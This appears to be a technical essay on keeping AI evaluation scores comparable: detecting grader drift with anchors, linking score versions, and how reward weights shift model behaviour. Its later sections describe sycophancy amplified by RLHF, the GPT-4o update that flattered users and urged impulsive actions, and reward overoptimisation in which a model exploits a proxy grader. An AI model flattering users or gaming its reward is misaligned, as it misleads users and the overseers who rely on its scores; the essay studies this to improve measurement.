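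The question about order is hard to apply as written. On the anchors, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, and the same was true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Under a strict reading, both pairs would need rescoring, but Zhang and Yang treat them as cases for calibration. The strict reading is probably better for a developer that has saved its old answers. Rescoring takes more calls, but it doesn't require assuming how the old scores relate to the new ones.

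The choice of anchors also affects the result. About 24 anchors were enough for graders working normally, provided the anchors included both sound and flawed examples. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not test separation because one of the two groups was missing. An audit applies only to the kind of material in its anchors. Mistral 3.2 would have passed an audit that used code, but it was almost useless for grading research proposals.

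### Separating a changed grader from a changed model

A developer can run this audit only if it knows that a new grader is coming. If the provider updates a hosted model without notice, the first sign may be a fall in scores. A developer that has just revised its reward weights is likely to blame the revision, and may undo a good change when the scores fell because the grader became stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The method is designed for a product whose answers an LLM judge scores continuously, but the reasoning also applies to a series of checkpoints.

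The method starts with a set of anchors, which are answers that people have already scored (Li used 200). After every five answers from the product, the current grader scores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a change in the product cannot affect the result. If the grader's scores move relative to the human ones, the grader must have changed.

For scores between 0 and 1, Li measures the gap between the grader's score y and the human score h as

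gap = (y − h + 1)/2

A gap of 0.5 means the two agree. Before monitoring starts, the original grader scores every anchor, and its average gap becomes the baseline. A lenient grader is therefore not a problem as long as it stays equally lenient.

The next step is a sequential test, which the developer can check after every result without increasing the risk of a false alarm. It works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. The test starts with a stake of 1. To detect a stricter grader, it multiplies the stake after each anchor by

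1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the grader has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li runs ten such tests at once, looking for stricter and for more lenient scores on each of five qualities. An alarm at 100 therefore limits the total chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

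Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and a stricter grader lowers the gap to 0.42. With λ at 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.08, and the stake passes 100 after 60 anchors. By then the product has generated 300 answers.

A second sequential test looks for a fall in the quality of the product's own answers. It uses the same grader, so a stricter grader can also set it off. Li combines the two tests with a waiting period of W answers:

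| Alarms | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Neither test raises one | No change |
| The anchor test raises one before the quality test, or within W answers after it | The grader changed |
| The quality test raises one, and the anchor test does not follow within W answers | The product changed |

If the quality alarm comes at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900, the rule identifies the grader as the cause when W is 300 and the product when W is 50. A longer wait means the rule wrongly identifies the product less often, but it delays the result.

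Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The new grader was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Because the quality test checks only for drops in scores, a more lenient grader could not have led the method to attribute the change to the product. Each set of 60 streams repeatedly simulates this one upgrade, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle others.

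A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it could set off both alarms. With W at 300, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in every stream of summaries. In half of these streams the product had also become worse, and Li still counts attributing the change to the grader as correct. A developer who gets this result therefore still has to check the model after recalibrating the grader.

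The anchor test also has to detect a grader change quickly enough. In another experiment, Li made the grader artificially harsher, used only 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 answers. The quality alarm usually came well before the anchor alarm, and with W at 50 the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

Li compared the sequential anchor test with a common alternative, an ordinary z-test on the most recent anchor scores, repeated after each new score. When nothing has changed, a single z-test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Twenty independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A monitor may run hundreds of tests, though each adds less risk when their data overlap. On chatbot answers, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and the sequential test did so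 in 3%.

A developer who tests only a few checkpoints a month could rescore all the anchors each time. Even a small set of anchors can be enough to detect a large shift. Sunkavalli found that regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five differences between versions, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

Li's method assumes that the human scores still reflect what the developer wants. If they don't, a gap may come from an outdated standard even though the grader is fine. The method also assumes that the grader changes in roughly the same way across topics, because it pools all the anchors. A grader that became stricter only about medical questions might not move the average enough to raise an alarm.

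The anchors must also stay representative of the answers being graded, which is difficult when reward weights change. Suppose the developer raises the weight on caution and the model begins to add long warnings to its answers. Suppose also that an updated grader gives long warnings lower scores than the old one did. If the anchors are short and direct, the anchor test would miss this change, and the developer would blame the model for the fall in scores. The developer can add answers from recent checkpoints to the anchor set, but should keep the old anchors and have people score the new ones.

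### Whether an upgrade improves the grader

A developer may accept losing direct comparability with earlier scores in return for a more accurate grader. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how often upgrading a grader improves its accuracy. They used four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as graders, and compared their verdicts with human labels on four datasets.

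On the three datasets where graders chose between two answers, only one upgrade produced a clear gain. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. It also helped on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. No MiniMax release was clearly more accurate than the one before it, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between consecutive releases. LLMBar has only 419 comparisons, so small gains may have gone undetected.

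Sampling a grader several times and taking the majority verdict was not a good substitute for a better model. With five votes, the smallest Qwen3 model reached only 48.2% on LLMBar, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Better graders still had biases. The latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers.

An upgrade can also make a grader more accurate but leave its scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Of the six open-weight graders that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 gave soundness scores closest to those of human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.35 or less for the others. But it also ranked the proposals in a different order than Gemma 3 did. A developer has good reason to adopt such a grader, as long as they first use it to rescore the old answers. When an upgrade brings no measurable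 gain in accuracy, keeping the old grader is simpler.

### Drift in human raters

Human graders change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters see two answers without the models' names and can choose one, call a tie or say both are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

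The increase also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so new voters can't explain all of it. Harder questions don't seem to explain it either, because it remained after the researchers allowed for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. People had become harder to satisfy, but their preferences between the two models were more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

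Drift can occur within a single day. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports on practical exams for medical students in which examiners also scored recorded performances. Examiners scored the same recordings about 6% lower late in the sequence than early in it.

A developer who asks people for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" labels should therefore not compare this year's labels directly with last year's. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating it each month from votes on other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise on frequently judged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can make the same correction by mixing some old answers into each new batch. Drift also matters for Li's anchors, because new human scores may be stricter than the original ones even if the grader has stayed the same.

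### One model as both reward and grader

Developers sometimes use the same model to reward answers in training and to grade the finished model. In *Autorubric* (2026), one Gemini model did both jobs, and the trained model's average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. With a GPT model as the grader, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The second grader scored newly generated answers, so the smaller gain may not be due to the grader alone.

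The gain can persist under another grader. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores from the project's own grader and two outside graders for three models before and after reinforcement learning. All three models improved under every grader, but by different amounts. Qwen3-4B gained 13.2 points with the project's grader and about 9.2 with each outside grader. Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 10.6 points with the project's grader and 11.1 and 6.8 with the outside graders.

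Sharing a model also means that a single update changes both the reward and the evaluation. The consequences depend on the kind of drift. Suppose the shared model scores caution, and the developer trains with GRPO:

| Effect of the update | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin shifts | Almost no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average | Every new caution score moves, though the model is no more or less cautious |
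| Order changes | The model learns to write different answers | The grader favours those same answers, so the change looks like progress |
| Resolution is lost | Caution has little or no influence on the reward | Caution scores stay flat, even if the model becomes less cautious |

When the same model grades both training and evaluation, the reward and evaluation scores can rise together for the same wrong reason. Using different models for the two jobs, which a later section discusses, makes this less likely, and the developer might notice if the two scores begin to disagree.

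Human-scored anchors can reveal that the shared model has changed, and rescoring saved answers can make the evaluation comparable again. The training is harder to repair because checkpoints from after the update were trained on a different reward, even though the developer's reward weights did not change. To find out what its last weight revision did, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the update and train again with a single version of the grader.

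## Linking old scores to new ones

The surest way to compare models across two versions of an evaluation standard is to rescore the old models under the new version. Sometimes the developer can't do this. It may have deleted an old checkpoint or kept the average score but not the answers, or it may have the money to repeat only ten of two hundred past tests. Linking means estimating how scores on one version translate into scores on another, so the developer can put a past result on the new scale without repeating the test.

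### Bridge runs and the linear link

A link needs some models or answers scored under both versions. In a bridge run, the developer applies both versions to the same models or saved outputs, usually just before retiring the old one.

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), an American review of school testing, describes the same design for students. Students who take both tests get tired, and questions on one may give away answers on the other. A frozen checkpoint has neither problem if each attempt starts with an empty context.

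The simplest translation is a straight line:

new = A·old + B

A corrects for a different unit and B for a different zero point. Linear equating chooses the two numbers so that the translated anchor scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the new ones:

A = new SD / old SD

B = new mean − A × old mean

Suppose an anchor set of saved answers has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 under the old version, and a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 8 under the new one. An old score converts to the new scale as A × old score + B, where A is 8/10, or 0.8, and B is 54 − 0.8 × 60, or 6. An old model that averaged 70 under the old version therefore gets 0.8 × 70 + 6, or 62, on the new scale. A new model that scores 63 under the new version is 1 point better than the old model, although it would appear 7 points worse if the raw scores were compared.

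Correcting only for the fall in the mean would give the wrong answer here, because the old model scored above the anchors' average and the new version shrinks differences from that average by a fifth. Subtracting 6 from the old model's 70 gives 64, which would make the new model appear to have lost a point. The pass mark also needs converting, from 65 to 58.

Some developers might instead fit a regression that predicts new scores from old ones. Its slope is A multiplied by the correlation between the versions. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope is 0.72 and the old model's 70 becomes 61.2. The reverse regression turns 61.2 back into 68.1, not 70, because each regression pulls its predictions towards the average. The National Research Council calls this method projection and excludes it from strict equating. Projection can give a good estimate of a single missing score, but a chart that mixes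 projected scores with real ones will make the old models look more alike than they were.

### How linking error accumulates

A and B are estimates from a limited number of anchors, so the translated score of 62 has its own margin of error. If its standard error is 0.8, the new model's true gain could easily be zero rather than 1 point, even if the developer measured the new model perfectly. Only a better bridge run can reduce this error, because running the new model on more items doesn't improve the estimates of A and B.

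The error grows when a comparison crosses several versions. To compare a model tested under version 1 with one tested under version 5, the developer has to apply four links in a row. If each has an independent standard error of 0.8 and the unit stays about the same, the combined standard error is

√(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.6

The total error is only twice the error of one link because independent errors partly cancel. If the same fault, such as an unrepresentative anchor set, affects every link, the total error can reach 3.2.

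A developer who can still run version 1 can avoid the chain by linking each new version directly to it, so any old score is one link away. Models tested under the same version need no link, and comparing them introduces no linking error.

### Item response theory

The linear link above works on whole scores, whereas item response theory works on individual items and can therefore link two tests that share only some items. Testing organisations use it for exams with many different question papers.

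The theory places test-takers and items on one scale. A test-taker has an ability, θ. An item has a difficulty, b, which is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success, and a discrimination, a, which controls how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

| Discrimination | Ability 1 below difficulty | Ability equals difficulty | Ability 1 above difficulty |
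|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

An item with high discrimination separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it. The Rasch model is a simpler version in which all items have the same discrimination. A more complex version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for reward models. Two tests fitted separately each have their own zero, but items that appear in both can connect their scales.

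Suppose an early group of models takes test 1 and a later group takes test 2, and ten items appear in both. The developer fits each test separately and sets each group's average ability to 0. The shared items have an average difficulty of 0 in the first fit and −1 in the second. Since the items are the same, the later models must be better by 1 on average. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty from test 2 puts them on test 1's scale. A later model with an ability of 0.2 moves to 1.2, and the developer can compare it with models that took only test 1. If the units differ too, the developer estimates the scaling factor A from the spread of the shared items' difficulties.

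All of this assumes that the ten items are equally hard in both tests.

### Linking item banks for AI models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) linked sets of test items through the models that had answered them, instead of through shared items. They took the results of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Fitting all the items at once would have needed too much computing, so they divided the items into subsets of at least 100 and fitted each subset separately. Because every model had answered every item, they could link the subsets with the same mean and standard deviation method.

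Once the items have difficulties on one scale, a new model needs to answer only a few of them. A program picks items close to the model's estimated ability and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 5,600 items in the bank, Li and colleagues needed 41 items on average to get within 0.157 of the ability estimated from the whole bank. Abilities run from about −3 to 3, so this error is small for a leaderboard, but it may be too large for comparing two checkpoints that differ only by a revision of the reward weights. Those checkpoints might also receive different items, so errors in the items' difficulties would no longer cancel when their scores are compared.

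In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) show how to add harder items without rebuilding the scale. They built separate Rasch scales for four behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Nine reference models answered each item 40 times, and their pass rates set the items' difficulties, which then stay fixed. When a new model answers some of these items, only its ability is estimated from the results. If the model is too strong or too weak for the existing items, a search program writes new ones that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also answer the new items, which places those items on the old scale.

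The method depends on keeping the nine models available, and it becomes less precise as new models get further ahead. If a new model is 4 units above the best reference model, an item that the new model passes half the time is passed by the reference model 1.8% of the time. The reference model then has a 48% chance of failing all of 40 attempts. If it does, the developer would know that the item is hard but have little idea how hard. Adding a stronger model to the panel before the gap gets this wide would help.

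The item bank of the Duolingo English Test, a language exam for people, changes continuously. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) link four quarters of the test's results, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They fit each quarter separately and choose one as the reference. They then use shared items to estimate a separate A and B for each of the other quarters, so no quarter is more than one link from the reference.

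Before linking, they remove shared items that behave differently from the rest. To do this, they fit a provisional link, drop the 10% of items furthest from it, and repeat up to five times. They also estimate the link 200 times, each time with a different plausible set of item difficulties and discriminations, which carries the uncertainty in A and B into every final estimate.

To test the method, Jewsbury and colleagues also fitted all four quarters together in one large analysis. The two approaches gave item difficulties with a correlation of 0.998. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the results of the larger analysis, but weaker evidence that the scale stayed fixed, since both rely on the shared items.

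### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The index gives each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, and each model a single ability estimated from its benchmark scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks link them on a common scale, so two models' abilities can be compared even if they took different tests.

According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Few tests can usefully measure both GPT-4 and Astra, because those that challenge Astra would have been too hard for GPT-4. The 41-point difference between them therefore depends on the models and benchmarks in between. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, which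 uses the data better than chaining separate links, but the comparison is still less certain than one between two models released in the same month.

New results can also change old scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's table and 142.7 in a later one, though the model had not changed. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. The difference would matter more to someone comparing two similar checkpoints, who should use scores from the same edition.

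Like any total, the index can also hide a loss in one skill behind a gain in another.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length, which it uses in place of difficulty.

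In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR re-estimated earlier models' time horizons on a new version of its task suite. Economists call this re-estimating a back series, which means recalculating past figures when the method changes so that the whole series uses one method. The January table lists horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR corrected its estimates in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Such a correction can also change the trend. The two Claude models came out nine months apart, and a rise from 60 to 320 minutes implies a doubling about every 3.7 months. If the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged, the rise would be from 60 to 256 minutes, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

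Mixing the two series could reverse a comparison. A new model with a corrected horizon of 300 minutes would seem behind Opus 4.5 if compared with the January value of 320 minutes, but ahead if compared with the corrected value of 256.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do most of the tasks in a suite, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Making those estimates precise requires longer tasks, because recalculation can only make them consistent.

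### The 1986 reading anomaly

METR could produce new estimates for old models, but schools can't retest children as they were two years earlier. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American students aged 9, 13 and 17, had this problem in 1986, when it wanted to compare its reading results with those from 1984 but had changed the assessment in between.

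*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes reading scores that appeared to have fallen substantially at ages 9 and 17 and risen slightly at age 13. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the drop "unbelievable" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Publishers of other tests had seen no similar drop. Officials postponed the report on long-term trends and looked for a cause. They considered whether news of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on a day of testing, had upset the students.

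Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment or estimate their effect from the existing data. Students in 1984 and 1986 had taken the test under different procedures, so a difference in scores could come from either the students or the procedures.

Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that an outside panel found the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had more questions about the students' backgrounds. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high for 17-year-olds, because stricter graduation rules had led more weak students to leave school. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented. She thought the fall in scores was real and happened partly because schools were teaching less phonics. Most of the panel replied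 that teaching doesn't change that fast.

To settle the question, NAEP ran a bridge study in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of students. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

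The National Research Council says that follow-up studies found several very small effects that together changed the results substantially. None was large enough to explain the fall in 1986 reading scores alone. Chall may have been right that some of the fall was real, but the bridge study gives little support for a large real decline. Zwick and colleagues still didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend report. NAEP's later list of reading trend years also omits 1986, going from 1984 to 1988.

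The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also recommended waiting until new items had appeared in two consecutive assessments before using them to measure long-term trends. According to NAEP's *Context Effects*, NAEP now keeps items together in fixed blocks, because an item's difficulty depends on the questions around it and the time allowed. When possible, NAEP gives the old and new tests to random samples of the same population and matches their results, so it doesn't have to assume that shared items behave the same in both tests.

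NAEP used another bridge when it changed its long-term assessment in 2004. NAEP reports that about 14,000 students in each subject took the old assessment, while 24,000 took the new reading assessment and 22,000 took the new mathematics one. The old version continued the trend up to 2004, and comparing the samples linked the old version to the new one.

An AI developer can repeat NAEP's mistake by moving old test items into a new harness, even if the wording of the items doesn't change.

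### When a link fails

No formula can convert old scores into new ones if the new version ranks the answers differently, as some of the grader upgrades described earlier did. A link can also fail less obviously, by working for the models used to estimate it but not for others.

The National Research Council describes a link between a North Carolina school test and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) that predicted the state's average well, but had to shift by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four other states, linked scores for individual students had a 95% confidence interval almost 2 standard deviations wide.

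Revising reward weights can create groups of models that need different links between old and new scores. Suppose the developer estimated the link 0.8·old + 6 on models trained with little weight on caution, and the new version gives cautious models 3 points less than that formula predicts. The formula would then convert an old cautious model's score of 70 to 62, but the model would score 59 if tested on the new version. A new cautious model that scores 60 would be 1 point better than the old one but would appear 2 points worse by the formula. Adding more incautious anchor models would make the estimate more precise without reducing the 3-point error. The developer can check for this problem by estimating the link separately on checkpoints from before and after a weight revision.

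A link also fails when the two versions measure different qualities. Virginia changed its school tests in 1997 and linked the old and new ones only in subjects where the content was similar enough. In mathematics for 13- and 14-year-olds, 596 students took both tests, and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.81. The link predicted the next results well for the whole state, but individual districts varied a good deal.

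For AI models, even a high correlation can mislead. If the anchor models range from very weak to very strong, the strong ones will probably do better on both versions, whatever each version measures. Two versions could correlate at 0.95 across such models even if one rewards caution and the other barely does. The difference would appear only when a weight revision traded caution for helpfulness. The developer should therefore include anchor models of similar overall ability that differ in the quality it cares about.

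### Anchors that training has touched

The most damaging failure for a developer is training on the anchor items. The new model then does better on them than its general ability would predict. When old and new scores are linked, this improvement looks the same as easier items or a more capable model. The usual calculation assumes that the items have not changed, so it treats the improvement as greater capability.

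In the earlier example, the ten shared items had a difficulty of 0 for the early models and −1 for the later ones, so the developer added 1 to the later scale. Now suppose that five of the ten were in the later models' training data and therefore seem easier by another 1.0. The shared items' average difficulty falls to −1.5, so the developer adds 1.5 instead of 1. Every later model then gets a score 0.5 too high, and every new item appears 0.5 too hard. A future model trained without any of the shared items and tested only on the new ones will also score 0.5 too high, because the new items' difficulties are inflated.

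Jewsbury and colleagues remove items that behave oddly, which works when only a few items have leaked. Here half have leaked, so the provisional link falls midway between the two groups of five, 0.5 away from each. The developer can tell from the scores that the groups disagree, but has to search the training data for the items to find out which group has changed.

The same thing can happen without any copied items. The National Research Council reports that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina improved somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. Because rewards or penalties depended on the state tests, teaching shifted toward their content, and earlier links became outdated. A reward component that closely resembles an anchor set could have the same effect on a model, even if training never used the anchors.

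A developer can link two versions of an evaluation by running old, frozen checkpoints on both. Later training can't affect this link, but the developer still has to check whether the checkpoints trained on items from the old version before they were frozen. If they did, their scores on that version will be too high, and the new version will look harder than it is. A later model that gets the same score on the new version as an earlier model got on the old one would then seem to have improved.

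## How reward weights change the behaviour being measured

A developer who freezes a standard, or links its versions carefully, can score two models in the same way, but the score may still mean something different for each model. People usually check a test against the answers that models give while the test is new, and they rely on the score if the high-scoring answers are mostly good. Revising the reward weights then trains the model to write different answers, and nobody has yet checked whether the high-scoring ones are still mostly good.

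### From weights to scores

Reward weights affect a test score only indirectly, by changing which kinds of answer training makes more common. The developer chooses the weights and the evaluation standard, but how the answers change depends on which of their features correlate with high reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out this middle part for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As described earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β). Let g be 1 for answers with some feature and 0 for the rest. If training is weak, the share of answers with that feature changes by about Cov(g, R)/β, with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. So a feature becomes more common if answers that have it earn more reward on average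 than answers that don't.

Since R is a weighted sum of components, the covariance splits in the same way:

change in share ≈ (w1·Cov(g, r1) + w2·Cov(g, r2) + … + wn·Cov(g, rn)) / β

The formula applies to any feature, including ones the developer never thought about. Raising one component's weight therefore changes every feature correlated with that component, such as length, tone or flattery.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In an invented example, the starting model agrees with users' mistakes in 30% of its answers. The developer's primary reward gives agreeing answers 0.4 less than correcting ones, and a component based on user feedback gives them 0.6 more. With β at 0.2, and the same reward for every answer of a kind, training has these results:

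| Weights | Reward gap in favour of agreeing | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 1.0, feedback 0 | −0.40 | 5% |
| Primary 1.0, feedback 0.5 | −0.10 | 21% |
| Primary 0.6, feedback 0 | −0.24 | 11% |
| Primary 0.6, feedback 0.5 | +0.06 | 37% |

Adding the feedback component alone or lowering the primary weight alone still leaves the model less sycophantic than it was at 30%, but making both changes leaves it more sycophantic. A developer who tested each change separately against a limit of 25% would approve both and might never test them together.

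The average reward gap doesn't fully determine how behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that almost never agrees with mistakes has little room to change, whatever the reward. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can also outweigh the average, so a feature that becomes rarer early in training may become more common later. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

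### Three outcomes of a weight revision

If the frozen score rises after a weight revision, the measured quality may have improved as the developer intended. The revision may also have had a side effect on a quality that the standard doesn't measure. In the running example, a test of helpfulness alone would have missed the loss of caution. The score may instead have risen because the model learned to exploit an error that the reward and the grader share. For example, if both give extra credit for a confident tone, a model that learns to sound confident will score higher without getting better.

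To find out which of these happened, the developer can have both checkpoints answer the same new prompts and score the answers with the frozen standard. The developer can then check the same quality independently, using either experts who don't know which model wrote which answer or a program that computes the correct answer. This check should not share a model or training data with the reward. Finally, people can compare pairs of answers and describe any difference they notice, and the developer can measure things the revision was not supposed to change, such as length, refusals and agreement with false claims.

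| Frozen score | Independent check | Open comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as much | No other difference | Intended change |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Another quality changes | Intended change with a side effect |
| Rises | Rises much less, or falls | Any result | Shared error, perhaps with side effects |

Suppose the frozen grader's caution scores rise by 0.10 on average and the experts' scores rise by 0.03 on the same scale. The 0.07 difference estimates the shared error. If the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.02, small enough to detect a difference of 0.07. Before attributing the difference to shared error, the developer should rescore the anchor set, because drift in the grader would also produce a difference.

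This test has two weak points. The experts may make the same mistake as the grader, since people also like confident answers. And the open comparison can only find differences that someone notices or thinks to measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both weak points seem to have mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as an attempt to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal mentioned earlier. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

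Before release, offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine, including those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm caused by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

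OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. It had to decide whether to launch when the measurements were good but the testers were uneasy. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI rolled out the new model from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

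Every offline evaluation score could have been accurate despite this side effect, because none of the deployment tests specifically measured the quality that had changed.

The A/B tests may have had a different problem, an error they shared with the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results of such tests, and the reward signal used the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings does well on them whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, so the shared error is an inference.

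OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have been enough to cause the problem when combined. That fits the invented example, where two acceptable changes added up to an unacceptable one. But OpenAI published no weights or test scores, so outsiders can't check whether the mechanism was the same. The case shows that the problem can occur in a large deployed system and get past several kinds of test. Measuring how much each change contributed would require comparing models trained with and without it.

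After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. A sycophancy test would detect a recurrence of this side effect but not a side effect involving some other quality.

### How far one reward can be pushed

Researchers had measured the same problem, overoptimisation, under controlled conditions three years earlier. Overoptimisation means training so far on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while the intended quality falls. Detecting it requires measuring the intended quality many times during training, which is expensive when people do the rating.

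Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

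"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimises against a proxy reward using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It measures how far the answers move from the starting model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when choosing from 1,000 answers and about 3.2 when choosing from 60,000.

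Two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β (which is not the KL penalty) describes how strongly it later bends down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that its predictions held.

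The proxy score kept rising well after the gold score peaked. A developer who used the frozen proxy as the evaluation standard would have seen steady progress while the answers got worse. This is the most extreme kind of shared error, in which the reward and the grader are the same model.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen very long answers of this kind in other experiments. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because under simple assumptions, choosing answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. Quality therefore still rises, though more slowly than the proxy score.

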